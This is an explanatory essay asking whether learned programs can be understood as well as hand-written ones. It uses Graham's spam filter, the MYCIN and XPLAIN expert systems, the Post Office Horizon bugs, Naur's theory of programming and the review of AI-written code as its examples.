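# Can learned programs be understood as well as the hand-written programs they replace?

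## Programs written by people and programs learned from data

A computer program is a set of instructions precise enough for a machine to carry out without judgement. A programmer can decide on the steps and write them down, as with payroll systems and lift controllers. Alternatively, a programmer can collect examples of the task done correctly and have another program search for a procedure that reproduces them. This second method is called machine learning, and speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT all use it.

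In a hand-written, or deductive, program, people choose the rules, and the machine derives each output from them, much as a reader derives a conclusion from premises. A learned, or inductive, program gets its content from fitting examples or experience, whether that content is a table, a formula, a list of rules or a neural network. Learned programs have replaced hand-written ones at many tasks, usually because they perform better. The replacement may come without an explanation of how it does the task, because its makers often cannot say why a given step is there, as the programmer of a hand-written program ordinarily can.

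Interpretability is the study of how learned programs produce their outputs, in terms people can use. Research of this kind began before it had that name. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count among its forerunners a 1969 study by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of what simple networks can and cannot represent. They also describe a gap between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and they think it may widen as models grow.

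### A spam filter, made both ways

The programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described building the same thing by both methods. He spent about six months writing software that looked for individual marks of spam. Three rules of the kind he had in mind would be:

1. If the message begins "Dear Friend", it is spam.
2. If the subject line is all capitals and ends in eight exclamation marks, it is spam.
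3. If the message contains the word "click", it is spam.

The third rule alone caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate messages marked as spam). Anyone who reads English can see what these rules will do. But the last few per cent of spam was very hard to describe, and each time Graham made the rules stricter, they caught more legitimate mail.

So he tried counting. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and his program counted how often each word occurred in each pile. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones, the program gives it the number

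p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

with each fraction capped at 1 and the result held between .01 and .99. This is an estimate of the probability that a message containing the word is spam. The 2 is Graham's thumb on the scale, there to protect innocent mail. To judge a new message, the program picks the fifteen words whose numbers lie furthest from a neutral .5, combines them, and marks the message as spam if the result exceeds .9. On his own mail Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives.

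The combining step is easiest to follow in odds. "Madam" has the number .99, which is odds of 99 to 1 that the message is spam; "shortest" has .047, or roughly 1 to 20. The program in effect multiplies the fifteen odds together. For one unusual spam that Graham worked through, the product is about 9.3 to 1, a probability of .9027, which is just enough to classify it as spam. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each word has a weight, such as +4.6 for "madam", +2.3 for "enter" and −3.0 for "shortest". The fifteen weights add up to 2.23, and the threshold is 2.20.

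Nobody chose those weights. Graham found afterwards, in the table, that "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, counted as heavily as any pornographic term. He did choose the doubling, the limits of .01 and .99 and a default of .4 for words never seen before, mostly by trial and error, so parts of the learned filter were still set by hand. He thought it was clearer than the rule-based filters of the time, which added up points. In his view, not even their developers could say what a point meant, whereas people know what a probability measures, even when its value is mistaken.

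### Neural networks, weights and training

Graham's table is readable because each weight belongs to a word. The weights in a neural network are harder to read. A network is made of many units, each of which does roughly what the filter does, multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The unit then applies a simple fixed operation to the total, such as replacing a negative number with zero. The units are stacked in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A weight in the first layer may still apply to something with a name, such as a word or a dot in a picture, but a weight in the tenth layer applies to the output of a unit that nobody has named, and that output depends on the nine layers below.

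Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error, and moves each one a little in that direction. It repeats this with new examples for thousands or billions of steps. No person decides what any particular weight should be. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn and not what they learn.

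Once training stops, the network runs as mechanically as the payroll system, and the same input with the same weights gives the same result. (A chatbot's answers vary because ordinary written code uses a random number to choose among likely next words.) People used induction only to obtain the program, and running it is as deductive as running any other program. It is therefore a little odd that trained networks are hard to understand, since every step can be inspected.

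### What the teacher does not know

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), written before any serious learning machines existed, Alan Turing proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it. He warned that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he wrote, the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. But he added that people achieve this only "with a struggle", and that most of the programs one could put into a machine would make it do things nobody could make sense of.

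Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contrasted the two kinds of program in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that if a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, it is because a person specifically programmed it to, but that when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it produces one word rather than another, or why it sometimes makes mistakes. He borrowed his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built", meaning that people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact form that will result.

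The contrast fairly describes how the two kinds of program come about, but it somewhat overstates how much of a hand-written program's behavior is intended. Nobody specifically programs in a bug, yet bugs account for a good part of what large software does. Turing's "struggle" is closer to most programmers' experience than Amodei's example of the tip button.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn those lines in a course and understand them. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) describes a single file in which the programmer Andrej Karpathy trains and runs a small language model, of the family that ChatGPT belongs to, using only Python's standard library. Karpathy's note at the top reads in part: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything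 else is just efficiency." But once trained, an object-recognition network consists of millions of weights, and although its makers can inspect every one, they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

Full access to a system is therefore not enough to understand it. Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding also requires a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for the board game Go, and however many rules a player has learned, the ones left out still matter. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that most of what a capable network contains can't be reduced to a few rules either, because it comes from a world full of particulars. An adult knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song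 has red ones. These facts can't be worked out from a principle and have to be learned. According to the 2019 paper, engineers who tried to compress networks that sort photographs could not readily get below about 100,000 numbers, and the small networks were no easier to read than the large ones.

Physics offers some hope, because the temperature and pressure of a gas are enough to predict its behavior without listing its atoms. Networks and brains may have similar summary quantities. Lillicrap and Kording doubt this for brains, because brain cells, unlike atoms, are not interchangeable. They leave the question open for artificial networks, where researchers can run any experiment they like. Researchers may find a language that describes trained networks well enough for people to write a network directly, without training, or they may prove that no such language exists.

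Compactness is a strict standard for understanding, though. A bank's hand-written software can run to millions of lines, and no one holds it all in mind, but its programmers understand it a part at a time, well enough to answer particular questions. The lack of a short description is stronger evidence that people can't grasp a network as a whole than that they can't answer questions about it.

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers who look for internal mechanisms work from the belief that networks have a description people can understand, but they do not yet share a formal definition of such a description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that current methods break a network's activity into parts that people find meaningful, but different sets of parts can fit the same activity. Because a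 convincing explanation may have equally convincing rivals, researchers need some check besides the feeling of having understood.

### Five tests of understanding

Understanding shows in what a person can do with it. Five abilities matter most, and Graham's filter can illustrate them all.

1. Trace an output to its causes: given the message that scored .9027, name the fifteen words responsible and how much each contributed.
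2. Predict behaviour on new inputs: foresee that a spam full of the words "perl", "python" and "scripting" will reach a programmer's inbox, as one did reach Graham's.
3. Locate and repair a fault: find that "offers" misleads the filter in a phrase like "this approach offers", and count pairs of words instead.
4. Prove a property: show that no message with eight of its fifteen words at .01 can ever count as spam.
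5. Justify why the procedure suits the task: explain that "madam" is good evidence because it turns up in spam and never in Graham's legitimate mail.

Predicting what a program will do is a test of understanding only if the prediction takes fewer steps than running the program, because anyone with a copy can run it and see what it does.

A person may manage one of these and fail the next. The score of the message that got .9027, for example, is easy to trace. But one of the fifteen words used to calculate it was "enter", which Graham calls a genuine miss. The word counts against a message because spammers use it in their unsubscribe instructions, and here it occurred innocently. If "enter" is given a neutral .5 and the other fourteen words are left alone, the score falls to about .49. Graham says that the method tolerates many misses, which may well be true on average, but the filter reached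 the right verdict on this message only because of one.

Tracing a program's steps and predicting its behaviour are also separate abilities. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Turing, who had the code, could in principle follow every step. The teacher of the learning machine he imagined is in the opposite position, able to guess what the pupil will do but not to say why. Engineers can also repair a network without understanding it well. They routinely plot the activity of its units to see whether learning has stalled, and adjust the training accordingly, but as Lillicrap and Kording observe, they learn little from this about what the network computes.

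Of the five, proof is the most detached from what the filter has learned. If eight words have a probability of .01, each contributes odds of 1 to 99. The remaining seven can contribute at most 99 to 1 each, so the combined odds can't exceed 1 to 99, or a probability of .01. This holds for every message with eight such words, and proving it doesn't require looking up any word in the table. But it doesn't establish that the filter judges well. A spammer who knew Graham's vocabulary could use the same theorem to get spam past the filter.

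Developers, users and scientists need different things from this list. A developer has to find and fix faults, which usually means tracing as well. A user mostly needs prediction, meaning a sense of when to rely on the output and when to check it. A scientist may want justification above all. Amodei notes that models have become better at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but biologists often gain no insight from the patterns behind the predictions.

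Regulators must consider inputs that nobody has tried yet, so a proof, or at least a firm bound on the possible errors, is more useful to them than any number of traced examples. Amodei says that high-stakes finance and safety-critical work often do not use such models because that bound is missing. He also argues against detailed interpretability laws because it is not clear what such laws should require companies to do. He runs a company that they would bind, but the difficulty is real, partly because "explain the model" could mean any of the five.

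When a bank refuses someone a mortgage, the law may entitle that person to an explanation. A useful one would trace the refusal to its causes and say why those causes bear on whether the person would repay the loan. Evidence that the bank's program is right about most applicants doesn't explain why it refused this one.

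## MYCIN, a hand-written medical program that could show its reasons

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on serious infections. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues built it at Stanford University in the 1970s. A doctor answered its questions at a terminal, and the program listed the organisms that might be responsible and recommended drugs. It was a forerunner of many expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. From the start, its builders wanted it to explain its advice, because they thought users would not accept the advice otherwise.

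Its medical knowledge took the form of several hundred if-then rules. William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, gives Rule 543 in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982). Slightly reworded, it has four conditions:

1. The patient's infection is meningitis.
2. The evidence about its cause is only circumstantial (the laboratory has not yet identified an organism).
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
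4. The patient is taking corticosteroids.

If all four hold, the cause may be *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1). The numbers, called certainty factors, show how strongly the rule supports each conclusion when its conditions definitely hold. Specialists chose them by judgement, whereas learned medical models get their numbers from records of past cases.

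Several rules may support the same conclusion. Rule 535 shares the first three conditions of Rule 543, adds that the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, and gives *E. coli* a factor of .2. When two positive factors *x* and *y* favour one conclusion, MYCIN combines them by the formula

combined factor = x + y(1 − x)

For an alcoholic adult on steroids, this gives .4 + .2 × .6 = .52. The second rule adds a fifth of the .6 remaining between .4 and certainty (1), and the rules give the same result in either order. If a rule's conditions are uncertain, the program scales down the rule's factor before combining it.

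### One step of a consultation

MYCIN chose its questions by backward chaining, which means working back from a goal to the facts needed to reach it. To find the cause of an infection, it collected the rules with conclusions about causes and made their conditions into new goals. It then looked for rules that could settle those goals, and repeated this until it reached a fact that it had to ask the doctor for.

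In one of Clancey's transcripts, a patient, J. Smith, has bacterial meningitis, and question 23 is whether he is a "compromised host", a person with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The doctor types WHY again and gets Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. After a third WHY, MYCIN prints Rule 543, with its first three conditions marked as established and the fourth still open.

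The doctor then answers no to question 23. Using Rules 343 and 395, the program infers that the patient has not received steroids without asking another question, and Rule 543 fails on its fourth condition. After the consultation, the doctor asks how the program knew that the patient had not received steroids, and it prints the number of the rule and of the question. A doctor can use this trace to check a weak step in the reasoning. Because steroids suppress the immune system, the two rules assume that a patient without weakened defences has had no steroids. This inference fails if the doctor overlooked the steroids when judging the patient's defences.

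The HOW command traced a conclusion back to its support. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows a consultation in which MYCIN has concluded that an organism can grow with or without oxygen. In reply to HOW, MYCIN prints that Rule 027 gave this conclusion .8 and the alternative, that the organism grows only without oxygen, .2. When the doctor asks how it established the result of a staining test, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

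These replies came from the same rules that the program ran, together with a record of which rules had succeeded and which had failed. The rule language had only about 60 building blocks, and each had a template for turning it into English. The explanations were mostly faithful, because the printed rule was the rule that MYCIN had used. Its account of how it selected and tried rules was slightly less reliable, because the explanation routines did not read the code that did this. They used what the programmers had written into them about that code, so a change to the code could have made the account false.

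A doctor with no knowledge of programming could trace how MYCIN reached a conclusion, but the certainty factors are harder to interpret than the rules. According to Clancey, the factors in rules about causes usually combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. The .4 for *E. coli* may partly reflect the danger of leaving that organism untreated, but the rule doesn't show how much. Graham's complaint that nobody could say what a point meant in a hand-written spam filter also applies to these factors.

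### What the rules left out

Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, that presented MYCIN's rules to medical students, because he thought rules taken from experts would be understandable and useful to learners. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, he reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

His main example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight years old. The drug binds in growing bones and teeth and may permanently blacken a child's teeth. None of this is in the rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay about the rule in 1975, soon after he joined the project, because he understood all its words but not why it was correct. Wallis and Shortliffe found a similar gap in a rule that pairs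 the antibiotic carbenicillin with another drug. The rule does not mention that the two work better together against certain serious infections.

The missing reason matters when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that tetracycline harms children's teeth can decide to give it to a child whose infection might be fatal. MYCIN could not work out when to set its own rule aside, and neither could a student who had learned only the rule.

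The strategy behind a consultation was also missing. Rule 535 requires the patient to be over 17 because people assume that children are not alcoholics. This condition comes before the one about alcoholism so that the program will not ask about a child's drinking, but nothing in the rule distinguishes this precaution from medical evidence. MYCIN tried competing rules in order of their numbers, which reflected when someone had typed them in rather than any medical reason. A student who watched the program ask about alcoholism before steroids might look for a diagnostic principle that did not exist.

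MYCIN performed well in formal evaluations without any of this knowledge. The specialists had not simply withheld it. Clancey found that doctors very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave halting reasons they plainly did not use in their ordinary thinking. An experienced doctor goes straight from the child's age to a different drug, because the steps in between are the same every time.

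Some of the reasons doctors do give are false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Researchers had discredited this explanation, but Clancey thought it still helped people remember the rule. A justification can therefore help people apply a procedure correctly while misleading them about why it works. To pass the fifth test of understanding, a person needs a true reason.

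### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the code

William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought this was a general weakness of explanations made from code. He argues in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that translating a program's code into English can convey what the program does, but usually not why doing it is reasonable. Programmers need the reasons only while writing the program, and the reasons do not appear in the finished code. Programmers can store written explanations alongside the code, but nothing ensures that the explanations are updated when the code changes.

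Swartout's remedy, presented in full in *XPLAIN* (1983), was to have a computer write the program from the reasons behind it. He worked from an existing program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. People wrote two collections for XPLAIN to start from, one of facts about the heart and the drug and one of general principles of treatment. An automatic programmer used the principles to break the goal of giving digitalis safely into smaller and smaller steps until it had code that could run. It kept a record of every step, and XPLAIN drew its explanations from that record.

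Suppose the finished program asks for the patient's blood calcium level, and the user asks why. With MYCIN's method, the answer would be that a rule about the dose uses the calcium level. XPLAIN could add that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so a patient with high calcium should have less of the drug. The automatic programmer had derived the calcium check from this reason, so the explanation also accurately described where the check came from.

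The method works only where somebody can write down the reasons, and Clancey's doctors often could not. The justifications also have to stop somewhere. XPLAIN is given the principle that a doctor should reduce the dose of a drug when another condition adds to its dangers, and it has no further justification for that principle. Clancey also noticed this problem with the tetracycline rule, where a full explanation soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. How much justification is enough depends on what the listener already knows. Most people are satisfied with "it discolours the teeth" because they already know why nobody wants black teeth.

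By 1993 Clancey had come to doubt that a rule has one objective justification to record. People can give many reasons for or against the same rule as circumstances change. He thought it more useful to record what had gone wrong with the previous version and why it was changed.

### Do the names explain anything?

MYCIN's rules look clear partly because they contain words such as "meningitis" and "alcoholic". If an organism is round and tests negative with a common stain, Rule 009 concludes with a certainty of .8 that it is *Neisseria*. In the program's code, the rule contains the tokens GRAMNEG, COCCUS and NEISSERIA. If a programmer replaced each token throughout the system with a meaningless one, such as G0034, MYCIN would reach the same conclusions with the same certainty factors. But its answers to WHY would be useless, because the English templates get their medical vocabulary from the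 tokens.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against such names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding. Clancey had made a similar mistake when he labelled a printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows". No entry in the system stated even that *E. coli* is a bacterium, and he later decided that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

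The AI researcher John Wentworth extended the point to a comparison with neural networks in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a small diagram of causes in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The calculations do not depend on the words that make the diagram seem clear, and the same calculations could describe how the season affects a person's sleep through room temperature and exercise. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world. A label such as "tree" does not establish that connection, and he thinks checking whether a labelled part really tracks trees is no easier than checking a unit in a neural network.

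As MYCIN's developers added rules, the term "significance" came to cover both whether there was evidence of infection and whether a laboratory culture was free of contamination. Clancey observed that this need not harm performance, provided each rule still had the right effect on the others. But a reader who relied on the name would have misunderstood what the program was computing.

The names did have one practical use that Wentworth's diagram leaves out. When MYCIN asked whether a patient was an alcoholic, the doctor read the word, looked at the actual patient and typed an answer, so a person who understood the word connected the program to the world. A network that takes in the pixels of a photograph has no such person supplying its intermediate facts. However, the doctor provided this connection only for the facts he or she entered, and MYCIN computed "significance" itself.

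One reader of Wentworth's post replied that a structured model limits the kind of work its parts can do. In a causal diagram, a known procedure combines the local connections, whereas a trained network may be carrying out almost any computation. Researchers would consider it major progress to discover that a network was in effect running such a procedure on a large diagram, and someone who starts with the diagram already knows this. Someone else partly agreed, but noted that a network's wiring also limits which parts can affect which.

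A structured model may also be easier to understand because it needs far fewer parts than a network for the same task. One reply under the post pointed out that a model with five unlabelled numbers is obviously easier to understand than one with five thousand, but allowed that the advantage means little if the choice is between a trillion and a quadrillion. On this view, Wentworth's title claims more than he has shown, which is only that structured models can also become too large to understand.

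A program can be predictable even when its label is false. Another reader imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads its code can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. The detector would be uninterpretable by Wentworth's standard, because "tree" is the wrong name for what it detects. But by the tests of prediction and repair, a programmer understands it rather well, and could rename it "green detector" without learning anything new about how it works.

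One reply is that hand-written programs are clear because people designed them. Someone who chose what every unit in a neural network means and set the weights to match could explain that network too, while a diagram with a billion parts inferred from data would have no useful names for those parts. But people can design only what they know how to specify, and they use learning for many tasks because they don't know how to specify them.

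Design also helps later readers only if they can recover what the designers intended. When Clancey and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors, who were still available to ask, to work out what the rules and conditions were for.

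## The Post Office's Horizon system and code written by AI

MYCIN was small, and Clancey could still ask the people who wrote its rules what the rules meant. Most commercial software is far larger, several companies may have built parts of it, and outsiders rarely learn how well anyone understands it. They did learn this about Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, because its faults became the subject of court cases.

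Subpostmasters, who run Post Office branches as independent operators, began keeping their accounts on Horizon in late 1999. If Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually expected the subpostmaster to make it up. Nina Lloyd reported in *Post Office scandal* in October 2026 that around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted after Horizon made it appear that money was missing. Some went to prison and some took their own lives. By the end of September 2026, 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation.

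In 2019, in a case brought by Alan Bates and other subpostmasters, the High Court had to decide whether Horizon contained bugs that could make branch accounts wrong. Mr Justice Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) describes a system that handled about 6 million transactions a day and did little more than arithmetic with them. The system was still enormous, with more than 100,000 documents describing it, according to Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness. He did not think this unusual, because the banks he had worked for had systems at least as complicated, built up over 30 or 40 years, with parts that "nobody dares touch".

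Horizon also had a strong safeguard, double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction has two sides that cancel out. If a customer pays £8.40 for a book of stamps, the branch's cash goes up by £8.40 and its stock goes down by the same amount. Horizon's designers meant it to accept only transactions that summed to zero, and to record each one completely or not at all. The underlying database software gave similar guarantees. These safeguards are about as close as ordinary business software comes to a proved property, but they concern only whether the entries agree with each other, so someone still has to count the cash to check the entries against what is in the drawer.

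### How £8,000 became £32,000

Some subpostmasters also run an "outreach" service, perhaps for half a day a week in a village hall, and send cash to it from their main branch. In October 2015 Fujitsu opened a fault record about the branch at Dalmellington in Scotland, where a transfer of this kind had gone wrong. Fraser's account of the fault comes down to four steps:

1. A forced log-out should have closed a routine that runs after a user logs on. It left the routine on a list of unfinished processes.
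2. The subpostmaster logged back in and transferred £8,000. The delivery screen stayed up afterwards, with the Enter key still active.
3. The subpostmaster pressed Enter, and the program checked whether the list was empty. Because the old routine was still on it, the program treated the transfer as unfinished and ran the last part again, recording the cash a second time.
4. The subpostmaster pressed Enter twice more, with the same result each time. Horizon now showed £32,000.

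The extra £24,000 is easy to explain once the steps are known. Each repeat was presumably balanced on its own, so the rule that entries must sum to zero would not have stopped it.

When Fujitsu searched its records for cash pouches with duplicate identification numbers, it found 112 possible cases going back to February 2010, 65 of them in the first year. The subpostmaster or the Post Office had corrected 108 of the 112 individually at the time, but neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu realised before late 2015 that there was a bug. In the Post Office's defence, its barrister pointed out in court that an outsider could not tell this fault from a person recording the same cash twice by mistake, but Fraser thought this helped the other side.

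On the evidence before him, Fraser found that no subpostmaster had paid for losses caused by this bug. It mainly shows how long a simple fault can go unrecognised in a system that thousands of people use every day. Worden had argued that a software error would occur so often, and in so many branches, that the Post Office would soon suspect it. Fraser rejected this as supposition. Several of the bugs occurred only after an unlucky combination of events, such as a power or network failure at a precise moment, and a few cases a year among thousands of branches look like mistakes by the people running them.

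### Faults that were easy to find once somebody looked

Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 entries, although some of them could not affect branch accounts. When Fujitsu investigated properly, it was often quick. One bug involved a "suspense account", where a branch records a discrepancy until someone resolves it. A change in July 2011 to how Horizon archived old data left some records from late 2010 where the program could still find them. Every year, when the same accounting period recurred, the old figures reappeared as if they were new. One branch was about £9,800 short as a result.

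Two branches complained to the Post Office the first time this happened. The Post Office wrote off the amounts without asking Fujitsu to investigate. The fault came back a year later, and one branch's complaint reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013. Fujitsu had found the root cause by 28 February, three days later, although the corrected code did not reach all branches until October.

Another bug occurred when a subpostmaster pressed "cancel" while closing an accounting period with an unresolved discrepancy, then carried on in the same session. The discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the central accounts. Fujitsu opened a record in September 2010 after a subpostmaster rang about £109. Eight days later, Fujitsu had recorded which one file needed changing, and the fix passed testing in mid-October.

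Although nobody understood Horizon as a whole, engineers could trace a known fault to a particular piece of code and correct it. They relied on two ordinary features of hand-written software: each file had a job that someone could describe, and the faulty behaviour departed from what everybody agreed the program should do. Usually neither is true of a network that misreads a photograph. Even so, some repairs to Horizon introduced new faults, which make up one of Fraser's 29 entries.

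Fujitsu had more trouble with the Callendar Square bug, named after a branch in Falkirk. A component called Riposte, which copied data between branches and the central computers, sometimes failed to release a lock. The copying then stopped for a while, and a transfer of cash between two parts of a branch could go through twice. Fujitsu had to wait for Escher, the company that supplied Riposte, to fix it. In February 2006 Anne Chambers of Fujitsu wrote in an email that the problem had "been around for years" and affected a number of sites most weeks. Fraser found that its effects lasted from 2000 to 2010.

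### Why the subpostmasters could not contest the figures

As far as Fraser could tell, neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office told subpostmasters about the Riposte problem. A subpostmaster had the terminal, its printed reports and a helpline. The terminal gave no warning of the "cancel" bug. For the suspense account, the detailed audit trail would have given the correct balance, but the management data that the Post Office argued was good enough would have been wrong. Someone in a branch could know that the cash had not gone missing and still be unable to show what had happened instead.

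Even an expert could struggle to find out about Horizon's bugs. The Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, and a jury convicted her in 2010. Her expert was Professor McLachlan, and the Post Office's was Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu. Torstein Godeseth's *First Witness statement*, made in the later civil case, says McLachlan recalled learning of the Callendar Square bug extremely close to the date first set for Misra's trial. It also says the bug had not affected her branch. That may be so, but a defendant who learns of one bug so late is poorly placed to ask about the others.

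The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its findings on who knew what. The first volume of its final report covers the human impact and compensation. The remaining five will cover events from Horizon's beginnings onwards. In July, Sir Wyn Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing them.

### The presumption that a computer was working

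English law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the prosecution to prove that a computer was operating properly before a court could admit a document the computer had produced. The Post Office and others complained that sound prosecutions might fail on this technicality, and the Law Gazette records that the Post Office "got its way". The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament then repealed the section. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says the presumption was always questionable because the Law Commission's conclusions were mistaken.

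A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. But for Horizon that evidence was in Fujitsu's fault records, and a subpostmaster needed some idea of what to look for before asking to see them. The presumption might be harmless for a pocket calculator, which anyone can check by hand, but it is much harder for a defendant to rebut when the accuser's supplier holds the only means of checking.

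The government disputes how much the presumption is to blame. When it opened a consultation in January 2025 with *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributed the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption could protect against a party who misleads the court. The government also worried about delay if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. These are fair points. Section 69 might not have saved Misra, since Fujitsu was willing to provide a witness. But if the prosecution had been required to show first that Horizon worked, somebody would at least have had to ask Fujitsu before the trial what had been going wrong.

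Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records two attempts to change the law. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back in February. In March she proposed a milder scheme, under which a court would have to be reasonably satisfied that challenged computer evidence was reliable. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot said that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. He also relayed the minister's comparisons with other countries, including Germany, where systems must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on their output. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment.

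Arbuthnot noted that the minister's plan would leave the presumption in place. In a speech also in Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how somebody harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the rules on expert and hearsay evidence.

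The meaning of "operating correctly" was clear for Horizon. If £8,000 left the safe, the accounts should show that £8,000 had left. Courts will have more trouble applying the phrase to evidence from a learned program, which can give a wrong answer even when it runs exactly as its weights specify.

### Naur's theory of what programmers know

Fujitsu found the suspense account bug in three days partly because it still employed people who knew the system. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur explained why such knowledge matters in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*. He argued that programming mainly produces a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means being able to do certain things. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how its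 parts correspond to things in the world and why each part is as it is, and can see how best to change it when somebody wants something new.

Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. One group wrote it, and a second group tried to extend it for a slightly different language. The second group had the full code, ample documentation and the first group's advice, but several of its proposals ignored features the design already had and added patches that would have spoiled the design. The original programmers spotted this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Years later, after other people had taken over the compiler without the first group's help, Naur found the original structure still visible but made useless by additions.

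He concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone. He thought a new team might do better to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

Worden's description of bank software and the experience of Clancey's team with MYCIN both fit Naur's account well. Worden listed "corporate amnesia" among the software's troubles, and a part that nobody dares touch is one whose theory has been lost. But Naur's conclusion is too strong. He supports it with a couple of cases from his own experience, and programmers do take over abandoned code and slowly learn to repair it by changing things and seeing what breaks. They may never recover the original reasons, but they can develop a working theory of their own if they spend the time.

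### When no person wrote the code

AI-written code may have no original theory to recover. Google reports that AI generates about 75% of its new code. In July 2026, an AI-assisted port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful reading, one reviewer would need more than 1,300 hours to read it all, or about eight months of full-time work.

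Code like this is hard to classify as either hand-written or learned. A learned program wrote it, and perhaps no person chose its individual steps. But it is ordinary code, with named parts and instructions that a programmer can follow one at a time, so the methods that found Horizon's bugs still work on it. There may, however, be no one who can say why a given part is there. This is less of a problem for a port, because people who know the old version already have a theory of what the new one should do. When AI writes a system from scratch, no one has such a theory, except to the extent that whoever asked for the system worked out its design.

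A second person usually learns what a piece of code does during code review, when a colleague reads a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed a company whose management had told its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes written by AI were larger than other changes, with a median of 66 lines against 41, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The reviewers did not speed up, and the company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review.

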